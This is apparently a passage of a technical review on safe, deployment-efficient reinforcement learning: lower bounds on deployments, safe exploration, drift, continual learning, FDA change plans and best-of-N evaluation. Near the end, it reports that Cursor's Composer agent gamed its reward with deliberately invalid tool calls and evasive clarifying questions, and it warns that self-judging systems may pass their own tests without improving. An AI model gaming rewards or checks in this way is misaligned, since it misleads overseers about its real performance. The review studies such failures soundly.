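Spreading the learning over five deployments increased the share of new labels in all three cases, but also lowered the reward. With the medium incumbent, the share roughly doubled and nearly all the improvement over the incumbent disappeared. In the film experiment, more deployments had raised the reward when the incumbent was very poor, probably because that incumbent favoured bad films and almost any new film was better. Here, most labels do not suit a given document, so trying new ones usually lowers the reward.

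With the near-optimal incumbent, DEPSUE's five deployments did worse than recommending random new labels 5% of the time. The simple rule tried twice as many new labels, kept more of the reward and never fell below the floor. DEPSUE fell below it in two of 30 runs, which is within the error rate that Kiyohara and colleagues allowed. With so few runs, though, DEPSUE's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 22%.

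The floor also protects early and late users differently, because it applies to the average over all deployments so far. When calculating the surplus on Wiki10-31K, Kiyohara and colleagues capped the reward counted for each earlier deployment at 1.05 times the incumbent's. Even with this cap, four good deployments would let the fifth policy earn as little as 55% of the incumbent's reward. A music service might accept that for a short period, but a rule that applied the floor to each policy separately would forbid it.

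A system can show a larger share of new items without learning more about them. Kiyohara and colleagues treat exposure as a goal in itself, because it gives users variety and new items a fair chance. If a service shows 2,000 new labels in 5% of 500,000 recommendations, each label gets only about 12 tries, on very different documents. To judge a label from so few records, the system would have to use evidence about similar labels. Kiyohara and colleagues suggest using item features in the safety bound as a next step.

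## How many deployments does improvement take?

A popular service can collect a million records in a day, but reviewing a new policy before release can still take weeks. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that a new medical or teaching strategy must pass internal tests first, and that a new robot controller may require manual work on the hardware. Having more users speeds up data collection but not the review. The number of times the policy can be changed can therefore limit progress even when data are plentiful.

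*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of statistical challenges, describes a similar cycle in practice, with learning during each deployment and offline analysis between deployments. In the survey, a deployed algorithm may keep adjusting its policy as it runs. Huang and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which each deployment runs one fixed policy and any change to that policy starts a new deployment.

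### Counting deployments

An algorithm has deployment complexity M if, in every environment of a given class, M deployments are enough for it to find a nearly optimal policy. With probability at least 1 − δ, the value of that policy must be within ε of the best possible. Each deployment supplies at most N episodes, and the operator must fix N in advance.

Huang and colleagues study linear Markov decision processes, in which d known features describe every state and action. The expected reward and the probability of each next state are linear functions of these features. This strong assumption implies the completeness condition that stops errors from compounding when an operator evaluates a policy offline, so the difficulty here has a different cause.

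The definition also requires N to be polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and log(1/δ). Without this limit, one deployment would always be enough, because the operator could choose every action at random and use importance weights to evaluate every policy from the records. But with ten possible actions at each of 20 decisions, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of actions. At a billion episodes a day, a given sequence would occur about once every 270 million years.

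### Why one deployment reveals only the next few stages

Huang and colleagues derive their two lower bounds from environments that resemble a series of rooms. In each room, one of d doors leads to the next room and the others lead to dead ends. All dead ends give the same average reward except one, which gives slightly more, and the learner has to find it.

Suppose first that the learner may deploy only deterministic policies and already knows which doors lead onwards. It still has (d − 1)(H − 1) dead ends to check. A deterministic policy goes through the same doors in every episode, so each deployment measures only one dead end, even with unlimited data. To keep its chance of choosing the wrong policy below 10% in every environment, the learner needs more than half as many deployments as there are dead ends. With ten doors per room and H = 20, that is at least 86 deployments. The number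 required is of order dH.

Random choice removes the factor d. A random policy can try many doors in one deployment, and so can a mixture that assigns each user to one of several deterministic policies. But the factor H remains, up to logarithms, if the learner does not know in advance which doors lead onwards. Averaged over all possible positions of these doors, the probability that any of the N episodes in the first deployment reaches stage L is at most N / d^(L − 1). With ten doors and a million episodes, the learner has at most a 1% chance of reaching stage 9, whatever policy it uses. The next deployment can start from what the first one found, but it soon runs into the same problem at later stages.

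The theorem states that the learner fails with probability at least 18% in some environment unless

M > (H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a task with 1,000 stages and ten doors at each, a million episodes per deployment gives a minimum of 56 deployments. A thousand times as many users would lower this only to 42.

Real tasks can have this structure too. Huang and colleagues give the example of a treatment in several stages, where patients may drop out if an early stage does not help them, leaving the clinic with too few records to learn what works later. The problem remains even when the rules are the same at every step, because some states are still many steps from the start. In the video game Breakout, for example, a beginner never sees a screen with most of the bricks gone. When the rules are fixed in this way, the lower bound on deployments is of order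 d for deterministic policies and min(d, H), up to logarithms, for arbitrary ones.

The operator may need fewer deployments if episodes can begin in the middle of the task, as when an engineer places a robot at a late stage of an assembly job. This is not possible in medical treatment, because a doctor cannot start a patient at the tenth week.

### Algorithms that open one stage at a time

Huang and colleagues match both lower bounds, up to constant and logarithmic factors, with algorithms that explore the task stage by stage. The version for deterministic policies adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted reward, so the policy favours little-known actions in the first h stages. After each deployment, the algorithm measures how much uncertainty remained along the paths it took. If little remained, it moves on to stage h + 1; otherwise, it explores the first h stages again.

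This takes at most cdH + 1 deployments, where the operator chooses a constant c of at least 2. A larger c raises this limit but reduces the data needed per deployment. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, H⁹d⁶/ε⁴ episodes per deployment are enough for c = 2, and H⁵d³·⁶/ε²·⁴ are enough for c = 6. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this trade-off is exact.

The version for arbitrary policies needs only H deployments. Before exploring each stage, it uses data from earlier stages to predict which combinations of features each policy would reach there. It collects policies until together they cover every combination, then deploys an equal mixture of them.

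This second algorithm needs an extra assumption because its predictions always contain some error. If even the best policy for reaching a combination of features rarely reaches it, the algorithm may wrongly treat that combination as covered. The reachability coefficient ν measures how well policies can reach the hardest combination at any stage. The amount of data needed includes a term proportional to 1/ν¹⁴, so halving ν multiplies that term by about 16,000.

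Dependence on reachability is avoidable, contrary to what Huang and colleagues conjectured. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Deployment Efficient Reward-Free Exploration with Linear Function Approximation*, with an algorithm that uses at most H exploration policies and an amount of data polynomial in d and H, however small the reachability coefficient is. The algorithm uses the data to decide which states and actions to leave out of the problem.

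The data requirement is still large. The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Qiao and Wang, 2022) needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes over H deployments. For d = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.5, this is about 1.3 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

### An illustration: 20 stages in 40 weeks

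Suppose a task has 20 stages, each deployment opens one new stage, and each deployment takes two weeks, including review. Learning the whole task then takes 40 weeks, however many users there are. These numbers are illustrative, but the stage-by-stage algorithm for arbitrary policies does open one stage per deployment. The deterministic version with d = 10 and c = 2 could take up to 401 deployments, which is more than 15 years at two weeks each.

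If four of the 14 days go to data collection and ten to review, doubling the number of users would save two days per deployment, or 40 days out of 280. Halving the review time would save 100 days.

A different algorithm could use extra users to open several stages at once, but the number of users required rises steeply. *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* (Barnea, Levy and Mansour, 2026) calculates this trade-off for environments with a finite list of states and A actions. Many agents explore in parallel, and the learner changes their policies only between phases. Each phase is therefore a deployment, in which each agent runs one episode. With M < H deployments, any algorithm needs at least about A^(H/M) / M episodes in each. The table applies this formula to 20 stages and ten actions, leaving out constants.

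| Deployments | Time at two weeks each | Minimum episodes per deployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 weeks | 10²⁰ |
| 2 | 4 weeks | 5 billion |
| 4 | 8 weeks | 25,000 |
| 5 | 10 weeks | 2,000 |
| 10 | 20 weeks | 10 |

A service with many users might therefore finish in well under 40 weeks. But these numbers are minimums, and learning accurately takes far more data than reaching the last stage. Barnea and colleagues prove that H deployments are enough with about S⁶H⁶A/ε² episodes in each, where S is the number of states. For 100 states and ε = 1, that is 6 × 10²⁰ episodes, more than the table's minimum for a single deployment. The guarantee is polynomial, but it has no practical use in a task this short.

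### Keeping each policy nearly as good as the last

None of these lower bounds assumes any safety requirement, and the algorithms for H deployments ignore reward while they explore. In an appendix, Huang and colleagues sketch a safe version. It adds the constraint that each new policy may be worse than the previous one by at most ε:

value of the new policy ≥ value of the previous policy − ε.

They allow this small loss because a policy that never visits unfamiliar states cannot discover a better one.

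Their solution trains two policies before each deployment. An offline method that allows for the worst plausible case produces a cautious policy, and an exploration method produces a policy that seeks out unfamiliar states. Each episode follows the exploring policy with probability q and the cautious policy otherwise. If the total reward in an episode lies between 0 and R, exploring can cost at most R in the episodes that use it, so

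value of the mixture ≥ value of the cautious policy − qR.

If the cautious policy is at least as good as the previous deployed policy, setting q to ε/R satisfies the constraint.

Exploring in only a share q of episodes does not change the number of deployments, but each deployment needs more episodes. A method that needs N episodes of exploration needs N/q episodes in total. With R = 20 and ε = 1, q is 5%, so each deployment needs 20 times as many episodes. With ε = 0.2, it needs 100 times as many.

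In the illustration, an allowed loss of 1 would lengthen data collection from four days to 80. With ten days of review per deployment, 20 deployments would take 1,800 days, or almost five years. A service with 20 times as many users could still finish in 40 weeks. The operator could also explore faster by proving a tighter limit on harm. If the exploring policy can lose at most 2 compared with the cautious one, q can rise to 50%.

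The constraint compares each policy only with the one before it, so small losses can add up. Over 20 deployments, the last policy could be worse than the first by up to 19ε. An operator can prevent this by also comparing every candidate with the original incumbent, as a fixed performance floor does. As with EpsMix, the constraint holds only on average over users, so it does not protect those who get the exploring policy.

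The mixture also depends on the cautious policy being as good as the guarantee requires. Huang and colleagues rely on existing offline methods to produce such a policy, such as SPIBB, whose guarantees can be very weak when data are limited. They consider how to define safety in this setting an open problem.

Stage-by-stage exploration is another source of cautious policies. Once the learner has explored the first h stages of a task with H stages, it can compute a policy that is within ε of the best possible for those h stages. If the reward at each stage is between 0 and 1, this policy's total reward is at most H − h + ε below that of the best policy. The guarantee is weak early on. After five of 20 stages it allows a shortfall of 15 + ε, partly because a policy that does well in the first five stages may reduce the reward available in the later ones. The operator would have to keep the incumbent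 until the new policy's guarantee was good enough. Still, an algorithm that explores all stages at once offers no such guarantee if the operator stops it early.

### What a safety constraint adds

A safe learner needs at least as many deployments as an unrestricted one, because the safety constraint only removes options. The number of extra deployments depends on the constraint.

Limiting the share of episodes that explore modestly reduces how far each deployment reaches. In the rooms with ten doors, a million random episodes typically get through about six unknown doors. If only 1% of the episodes explore, those 10,000 get through about four. The learner then needs perhaps 50% more deployments, provided it can learn the right door from a single visit.

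Safety tests slow improvement further. If half the candidates fail and each failure adds two weeks, the 40 weeks become 80 on average. Keeping the total risk of a wrong approval at 5% over 20 tests also requires two to three times as many records per test.

An absolute ban on certain states can make later stages permanently unreachable, as the unsafe gap did for the fan. The lower bounds describe only how long it takes to open the stages that the learner is allowed to enter.

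### Problems that need only a few updates

In a bandit, the learner can take any action without first taking another, so the first deployment can try all of them, and very few policy updates can be enough. In the batched version, the learner divides its T rounds into M batches and may change its policy only between batches.

A rough calculation, leaving out constants, logarithms and the number of actions, shows how few batches the learner needs. After a batch of n rounds, the learner can discard any action that is worse than the best by more than 1/√n, so each round in the next batch loses at most about 1/√n. With two batches and a million rounds, the best plan is to explore for 10,000 rounds, which may lose up to 10,000 units of reward. The remaining rounds then lose about 0.01 each, or roughly 10,000 more. Balancing the losses in the same way over more batches reduces the loss per batch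 to about 2,700 with three batches and 1,600 with four. A learner that could update after every round would lose about 1,000 in total, and the number of batches needed to get close to this grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of T, the number of rounds.

Zhu and Kveton show that a performance floor is compatible with few updates. Their algorithm, SafePE (safe phased elimination), assumes that the incumbent always takes one action with a known reward. It works in phases:

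1. Use the confidence intervals from the previous phase to find the safe policy that collects the most data on the rarest remaining alternative.
2. Take each action in proportion to that policy's probabilities, starting with the incumbent action. Continue until the error in each alternative's estimated reward is at most 2⁻ʰ, where h is the number of the phase.
3. Discard every alternative whose estimated reward is at least 2 × 2⁻ʰ below the highest estimate.

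The incumbent action always remains available, but the safe policy stops using it once every remaining alternative almost certainly meets the floor.

Halving the permitted error takes about four times as many records, so each phase is much longer than the one before. Zhu and Kveton prove that T rounds contain at most log₂(2T) phases, which is 20 for a million rounds and 30 for a billion. With four alternatives and δ = 5%, the phase lengths in their algorithm allow even fewer, at most eight in a million rounds. Conservative UCB and similar methods may change their action a number of times proportional to T.

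SafePE loses little reward by updating less often, since its regret bound matches that of Conservative UCB apart from logarithmic factors. An operator who can review the plan for a whole phase at once would need only a few reviews. If each switch between actions counts as an update, SafePE makes on the order of K log T updates for K alternatives, because it takes each action in one block per phase.

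Learning with low switching cost applies a similar idea to sequences of decisions by limiting the number of times the learner changes its policy. One simple method changes the policy only when the data on some action have doubled, which can happen at most about 20 times per action in a million rounds. For linear Markov decision processes, Huang and colleagues describe a 2021 algorithm by Gao and colleagues that finds a nearly optimal policy with on the order of dH · log(dH/ε) changes, where d is the feature dimension, H is the horizon and ε is the allowed error. This number grows slowly as the operator demands more accuracy, but it is at least proportional to the horizon, so the total number of updates can be large even when there are few per episode.

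In such methods, the timing of each policy change also depends on the incoming data. Huang and colleagues object that this is hard to arrange when a new policy takes weeks to prepare. An operator whose review board meets monthly can plan for fixed-size deployments more easily than for an update that might be due any day.

### How often to update when data arrive anyway

Sometimes the training data do not depend on the deployed policy, for example when they come from a separate randomised trial. Deploying early then gives the operator no extra information. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026), in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*, study how often to update in this case. Training produces a new candidate policy every period, and the operator fixes the update schedule in advance, aiming to maximise reward while keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a set limit. An update is harmful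 if the new policy is worse than the one it replaces.

Waiting reduces this risk because improvement accumulates faster than noise. Suppose training raises the policy's value by μ per period on average, with random variation of standard deviation σ. Over h periods, the average gain is μh but the standard deviation is σ√h. The probability that an update is harmful is therefore Φ(−μ√h / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

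For μ = σ and 1,000 periods, a budget of one harmful update allows an update about every 6 periods. With a budget of 0.1, the wait is nearly 10 periods, and with 0.01 it is about 13. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 only roughly doubles the wait and reduces the number of updates from about 160 to 75. In general, Zhou and colleagues find that the wait grows with log(T/b) and the number of updates with T / log(T/b), where T is the number of periods and b is the budget.

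In their simulations with the clearest improvement, their schedule captured 82% of the gain from updating in every period while staying within a budget of 0.01. The best schedule with equal intervals captured 53%, because it could not update more often in the early periods, when learning was fastest. If improvement is slow and noisy, even a single update may exceed the budget.

The method estimates these risks from earlier training runs, so errors in the estimates can push the true risk above the budget. It also counts harmful updates without measuring the harm, so a disastrous update uses as much of the budget as a trivial one with the same probability of being harmful. If the deployed policy does supply the training data, a longer wait may delay both the release of the current improvement and the discovery of the next stage.

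## What happens in deployed systems, where users and conditions change?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that users and machines behave the same while a policy is in use as they did when the operator gathered the records. In practice their behaviour changes over time, as when listeners get tired of a song or a robot's joints wear out.

Importance weights cannot correct for changes in users' behavior over time, because they adjust only for differences between policies. Suppose the music service's users used to listen to song A 50% of the time and now listen 40% of the time. An estimate based on records from before the change would still value a policy that always recommends A at 0.5, and adding a million more of those records would not correct it. A change in who the users are is easier to handle. If the service now has more young listeners, and they behave as young listeners always did,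 the operator can give more weight to old records from young listeners.

Drift can also make the incumbent unsafe. When song A loses its appeal, the incumbent's value falls from 0.48 to 0.40, below the service's floor of 0.432. SPIBB and Conservative UCB would then fall back on a policy that violates the requirement. If the operator defines the floor as 90% of the incumbent's current value, the floor drops to 0.36 and the incumbent always meets it. If the floor stays at 0.432, the operator may have no approved policy left. Backup policies have a similar weakness. A robot with worn brakes takes longer to stop, so a backup policy that relies on braking may no longer keep it safe.

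The operator can at least measure the incumbent's decline without importance weights. About 400 recommendations are enough to detect a fall from 0.48 to 0.40, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the change. Rare harms take much longer to detect, about 160,000 decisions for a rise from one accident in 10,000 decisions to two.

### Many old records or a few fresh ones

An operator can reduce the effect of drift by using only recent records, but then has fewer of them. Suppose the candidate's advantage over the incumbent changes by at most v per day, the service gathers m records a day, and each record gives an estimate of the advantage with a variance of 1. The operator averages the last W days. A 95% lower bound must subtract 1.645/√(mW) for chance. It must also subtract vW/2 for drift, because the average record is W/2 days old. The total is smallest when

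W = (1.645 / (v√m))^(2/3).

This bound applies only to the day of the test. If ten days of review and two weeks of use follow, the advantage could shrink by another 24v before the next policy arrives. The table shows the smallest average advantage that would pass the test with 1,000 records a day.

| Drift per day | Best window | Margin for chance and old records | Margin for review and use | Smallest advantage |
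|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 65 days | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 0.001 | 14 days | 0.021 | 0.024 | 0.045 |
| 0.01 | 3 days | 0.045 | 0.240 | 0.285 |

In the last row, conditions change faster than the operator can test and release a policy. Even with unlimited users, no candidate with an advantage below 0.24 could pass, so only a shorter cycle or a better prediction of the drift would help. Drift also makes extra data less useful in the other rows, where ten times as many records per day reduce the margin for chance and old records by a factor of 2.2 instead of 3.2. The calculation needs a limit on v, and past drift is only a rough guide to future drift.

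If rewards are stable, a learner can eventually identify the bad actions and stop exploring, but if rewards drift, the operator has to reserve some traffic for exploration permanently. With 1,000 records a day and a 14-day window, reserving 1% of the traffic for an action yields 140 usable records, and the standard error of its estimated reward is about 0.04.

If the drift follows a trend, a forecast can be more accurate than an average. *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak et al., 2020) bases a safety test on such a forecast. The test uses importance weights to estimate the reward the candidate would have received in each past episode. It then fits a curve through these estimates and extends it to the period when the candidate would be in use. The candidate replaces the incumbent only if the lower bound on its forecast is above the upper bound on the incumbent's.

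Suppose a candidate would have earned 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46 in the last four months, while the incumbent earned a steady 0.47. The candidate's average of 0.49 is higher, but its forecast for next month is 0.44, so the operator should reject it. In simulations of a recommender and of diabetes treatment, the method kept the rate of harmful updates close to the permitted limit, while a similar test that assumed stable conditions often allowed more.

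Fitting a straight line to a long series and extending it by one step gives a forecast with about four times the variance of a plain average, so it needs about four times as many records for the same precision. The method also relies on performance changing smoothly, so it doesn't protect against sudden changes such as a competitor's launch or a broken sensor.

### The argument for never freezing a policy

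Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They criticise the usual practice of training a policy, fixing it at release and retraining it only when performance has fallen too far. Their argument applies to systems that cannot reach an optimal policy with the capacity and data available, but that still receive a trustworthy reward signal after release. It does not apply to a program that already plays checkers perfectly. They identify four sources of change, which affect the operator's evidence in different ways:

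- The policy's own actions change the environment. A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like. A new policy may therefore alter the very behaviour that the operator relied on to evaluate it.
- The environment changes for outside reasons, such as the seasons or ageing hardware, which makes old records misleading.
- The goals change. Old records can remain useful in this case, because the operator can recalculate their rewards if the logs contain enough detail.
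- New situations appear. Existing records contain nothing about them, as with the new films in the recommender study.

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. One agent kept learning for 250,000 steps. Another ran copies of the first agent's policy, saved every 30,000 steps, without updating them. The saved copies eventually did as well as the learner on an ordinary pendulum, but they got worse on the rusting one because policies trained at low friction had not learned to push hard enough. This pattern held across 30 runs. However, a simulated pendulum does no harm when it falls, so the learner's mistakes only reduced its reward.

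The main argument for freezing a policy is that an operator can test it thoroughly, catalogue its failures and establish limits on its performance before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies are no safer than adaptive ones, because they either degrade or need human intervention, and both carry risks. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning as a sign that adaptation is necessary for safety.

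This reply shows that a policy must eventually change, but not that it should change without a test. Much of the literature they cite restricts how a system may learn. They also accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of continual learning, but they object that people decide when and how it happens, which limits the system to what those people know. The disagreement is therefore about whether someone must approve each change.

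Frequent changes make approval harder. A release every five hours means about 1,750 releases a year. To keep the total probability of a bad approval at 5% over the year, each test can allow a probability δ of only about 0.00003. With monthly releases, δ can be 0.4%, and each test has 146 times as much new data. The error margin of a simple bound is proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/n), where n is the amount of data, so the five-hour test's margin is about 17 times as wide as the monthly test's. The five-hour test can therefore miss small losses that the monthly test would detect.

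Fast updates also let the operator replace a bad policy within hours. Behdin and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy for this purpose, but this works only where mistakes are small and reversible. Continual learning also depends on the reward signal. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that a degraded sensor can corrupt this signal, and a system that updates itself would then learn from the false readings.

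### Adapting without forgetting how to be safe

A policy that adapts to new conditions may forget how to act safely in the old ones, which matters if they return. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, prevent this by confining the parameters of a neural network to a certified region. The method has three steps:

1. The operator supplies a rule that labels an action in the old task as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. The algorithm lists every state that has at least one unsafe action.
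2. The algorithm calculates how far each parameter may move in either direction from its value in the old policy. These limits form a box. Every network inside the box must prefer a safe action in every listed state.
3. The network trains on the new task as usual. After each update, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to the edge.

To certify the whole box, the algorithm computes a lower limit on the total probability that any network inside it gives to safe actions. Suppose three of four actions are safe. If together they have more than 75% of the probability, at least one of them has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less than 25%, so the most probable action must be safe. A network can be safe without meeting this condition, so the box excludes some safe networks.

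Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. In the new task, the holes were in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important parameters but sets no firm limit on them. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Method | Listed states with a safe choice, old task | Safe episodes, old task | Success, new task |
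|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted training | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On larger grids, SafeAdapt stayed perfectly safe on the old task and did slightly worse on the new task on the largest grid. These are easy conditions for adaptation, because the network also received a label for the current task and could learn separate behaviour for each task.

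The certificate covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new holes while it learns where they are. Anisimov and colleagues also point out that the box may contain no policy that reaches the goal in either task. The method needs a finite list of states, and the box may become very small for large networks.

The certificate also assumes that the policy always takes its most probable action. In the example with four actions, a policy that samples its actions from its probabilities could take the unsafe one almost 25% of the time. Proximal policy optimization, the training method used here, explores by sampling in this way, so the certificate does not make exploration safe even in the old task. The operator's labels can also go out of date. If a new hole opens in the old lake, the certificate is still based on the lake without that hole.

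### Who gathers the data, and who tests the change

Commercial and medical systems handle updates very differently. The table summarises four cases.

| System | Source of new data | Check before release | Frequency of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Users' responses to the deployed model | No separate safety test in the published cycle | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' work with the deployed model | Benchmarks, to catch regressions | About every five hours |
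| Lyft's driver matching | Live matches between drivers and riders | Trials that alternate between policies, before the global launch | Continual |
| Medical device with an approved change plan | New clinical data that the manufacturer collects | Separate test data and criteria set in advance | From yearly or less to continuous |

Cursor Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues explain its training with a simplified reward: an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Under this reward, the model does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, accepted suggestions would rise by only about 1%, so the main benefit was fewer distractions.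 Behdin and colleagues present this as a success for continual learning, but the comparison is with the previous model, not with the same training on a slower schedule.

Jackson and colleagues report an A/B test of Composer, Cursor's coding agent, in which 2.28% more of the agent's edits stayed in users' code and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. But the model also learned to exploit flaws in the reward. The training system originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. The team noticed the second problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

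A safety test based on recorded rewards could have approved both changes, since they raised the measured reward. Even an exact lower bound on reward is useful only if the reward reflects what users want. Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to notice with real users than in a simulator. They also expect feedback to arrive less often as the agent takes on longer tasks, which would slow both detection and learning.

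At Lyft, a ride-hailing company, matching a driver with a rider moves the driver and so changes which matches are possible later. Behdin and colleagues describe Lyft's 2021 system as the first documented ride-hailing algorithm to keep updating its matching policy from live results. The system brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year and shortened pickup times. Before the global launch, Lyft ran extensive experiments that alternated between the old and new systems. Such experiments evaluate the learning algorithm as a whole, but they cannot cover every policy it will produce later.

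The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can also approve a plan for changing a device, instead of approving each change separately. Both the 2024 version and the current 2025 version of FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* ask the manufacturer for a list of specific planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The changes may be manual or automatic, but they must stay within the device's intended use.

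The FDA recommends keeping test data separate from training data, much as Thomas and colleagues do, and setting the criteria for success in advance. The manufacturer should also specify in its plan what triggers retraining, such as observed drift in the data, and how newer data will supplement or replace older data. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the change does not go ahead. The manufacturer should compare each new version with both the original device and the latest version to guard against small losses adding up.

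Many medical devices are easier to test than a reinforcement learning policy. A scan looks the same whichever version of the software reads it, so the manufacturer can run a new version on stored scans without importance weights. Software that chooses ventilator settings is harder to test, because the patient's outcome depends on the setting.

Few manufacturers use these plans so far. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study in which only 43 of the 794 devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had an approved plan. The researchers called this a possible missed opportunity and said the barriers to adoption remain unidentified.

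If the task changes, the test has to change as well. In their survey of self-improving robots, Zhou and colleagues warn that a system that judges changes to its own test could learn to pass it without getting better. They therefore require an independent evaluator that the system cannot read, train on or modify. When people add new tasks to this evaluator, old and new scores are no longer comparable, so the operator must retest earlier versions or keep a fixed set of tasks for comparison.

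### Choosing among a language model's responses

A company that rents access to a language model usually cannot retrain it, but it can draw N responses to each prompt and show the user the one that a separate scoring model ranks highest. This is called best-of-N sampling. With N = 1, the company uses the original model, and a larger N moves the policy further from that model.

Ordinary importance weights are of little use here because a response is a long series of token choices, and its weight is the product of their probability ratios. Suppose each token's ratio typically differs from 1 by about 10%, independently of the others. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the mean squared weight is then about e^(1000 × 0.1²) = e¹⁰, or 22,000, so the company needs roughly 22,000 times as many records as it would if it ran the new policy. For 500 tokens, the factor is about 150. Many suppliers also do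 not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the weights.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid both problems by using the rank of each response. Let F be the share of the original model's responses to a prompt that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, and it could be any of the N draws. If exact repeats are negligible, its weight is therefore

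w = N · F^(N−1).

For N = 8, a response at the top has a weight of 8, one at the 90th percentile has 3.8, and the median response has 0.06. The weight never exceeds N, however long the response is, so N works like the ratio cap β. The support condition always holds, because best-of-N can only select a response the original model could have produced. The mean squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), which is about 4 for N = 8 and 128 for N = 256.

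To estimate F, the company draws extra responses to the same prompt and counts how many score lower. The same responses work for every value of N. Schweisthal and colleagues combine these weights with predicted rewards in a doubly robust estimator.

The scoring model alone cannot show which N is best. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score kept rising with N, while the share of correct answers could peak and then fall. A large N favours responses whose quality the scoring model overestimates. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore propose a rule, Safe Improvement, that computes a lower bound on each candidate N's gain over N = 1. The bounds are jointly valid, so they still hold after searching for the best N. The rule picks the N with the highest bound, or keeps N = 1 if no bound is above zero. In large samples, the chosen policy is at least as good as the original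 model with probability at least about 1 − δ.

In a test on GSM8K with Qwen3.5-4B, always using N = 256 and choosing N from predicted rewards alone both often gave worse results than N = 1. Safe Improvement made fewer harmful choices than a rule that picked the N with the highest doubly robust estimate. Large values of N remain hard to evaluate. In a simulation, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's value was 0.052 wide at N = 8 and 0.455 wide at N = 256.

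The recorded rewards still go out of date if the supplier replaces the model or users start asking different questions. But the method needs only one recorded reward per prompt, and the company can generate the extra responses without showing them to any user.
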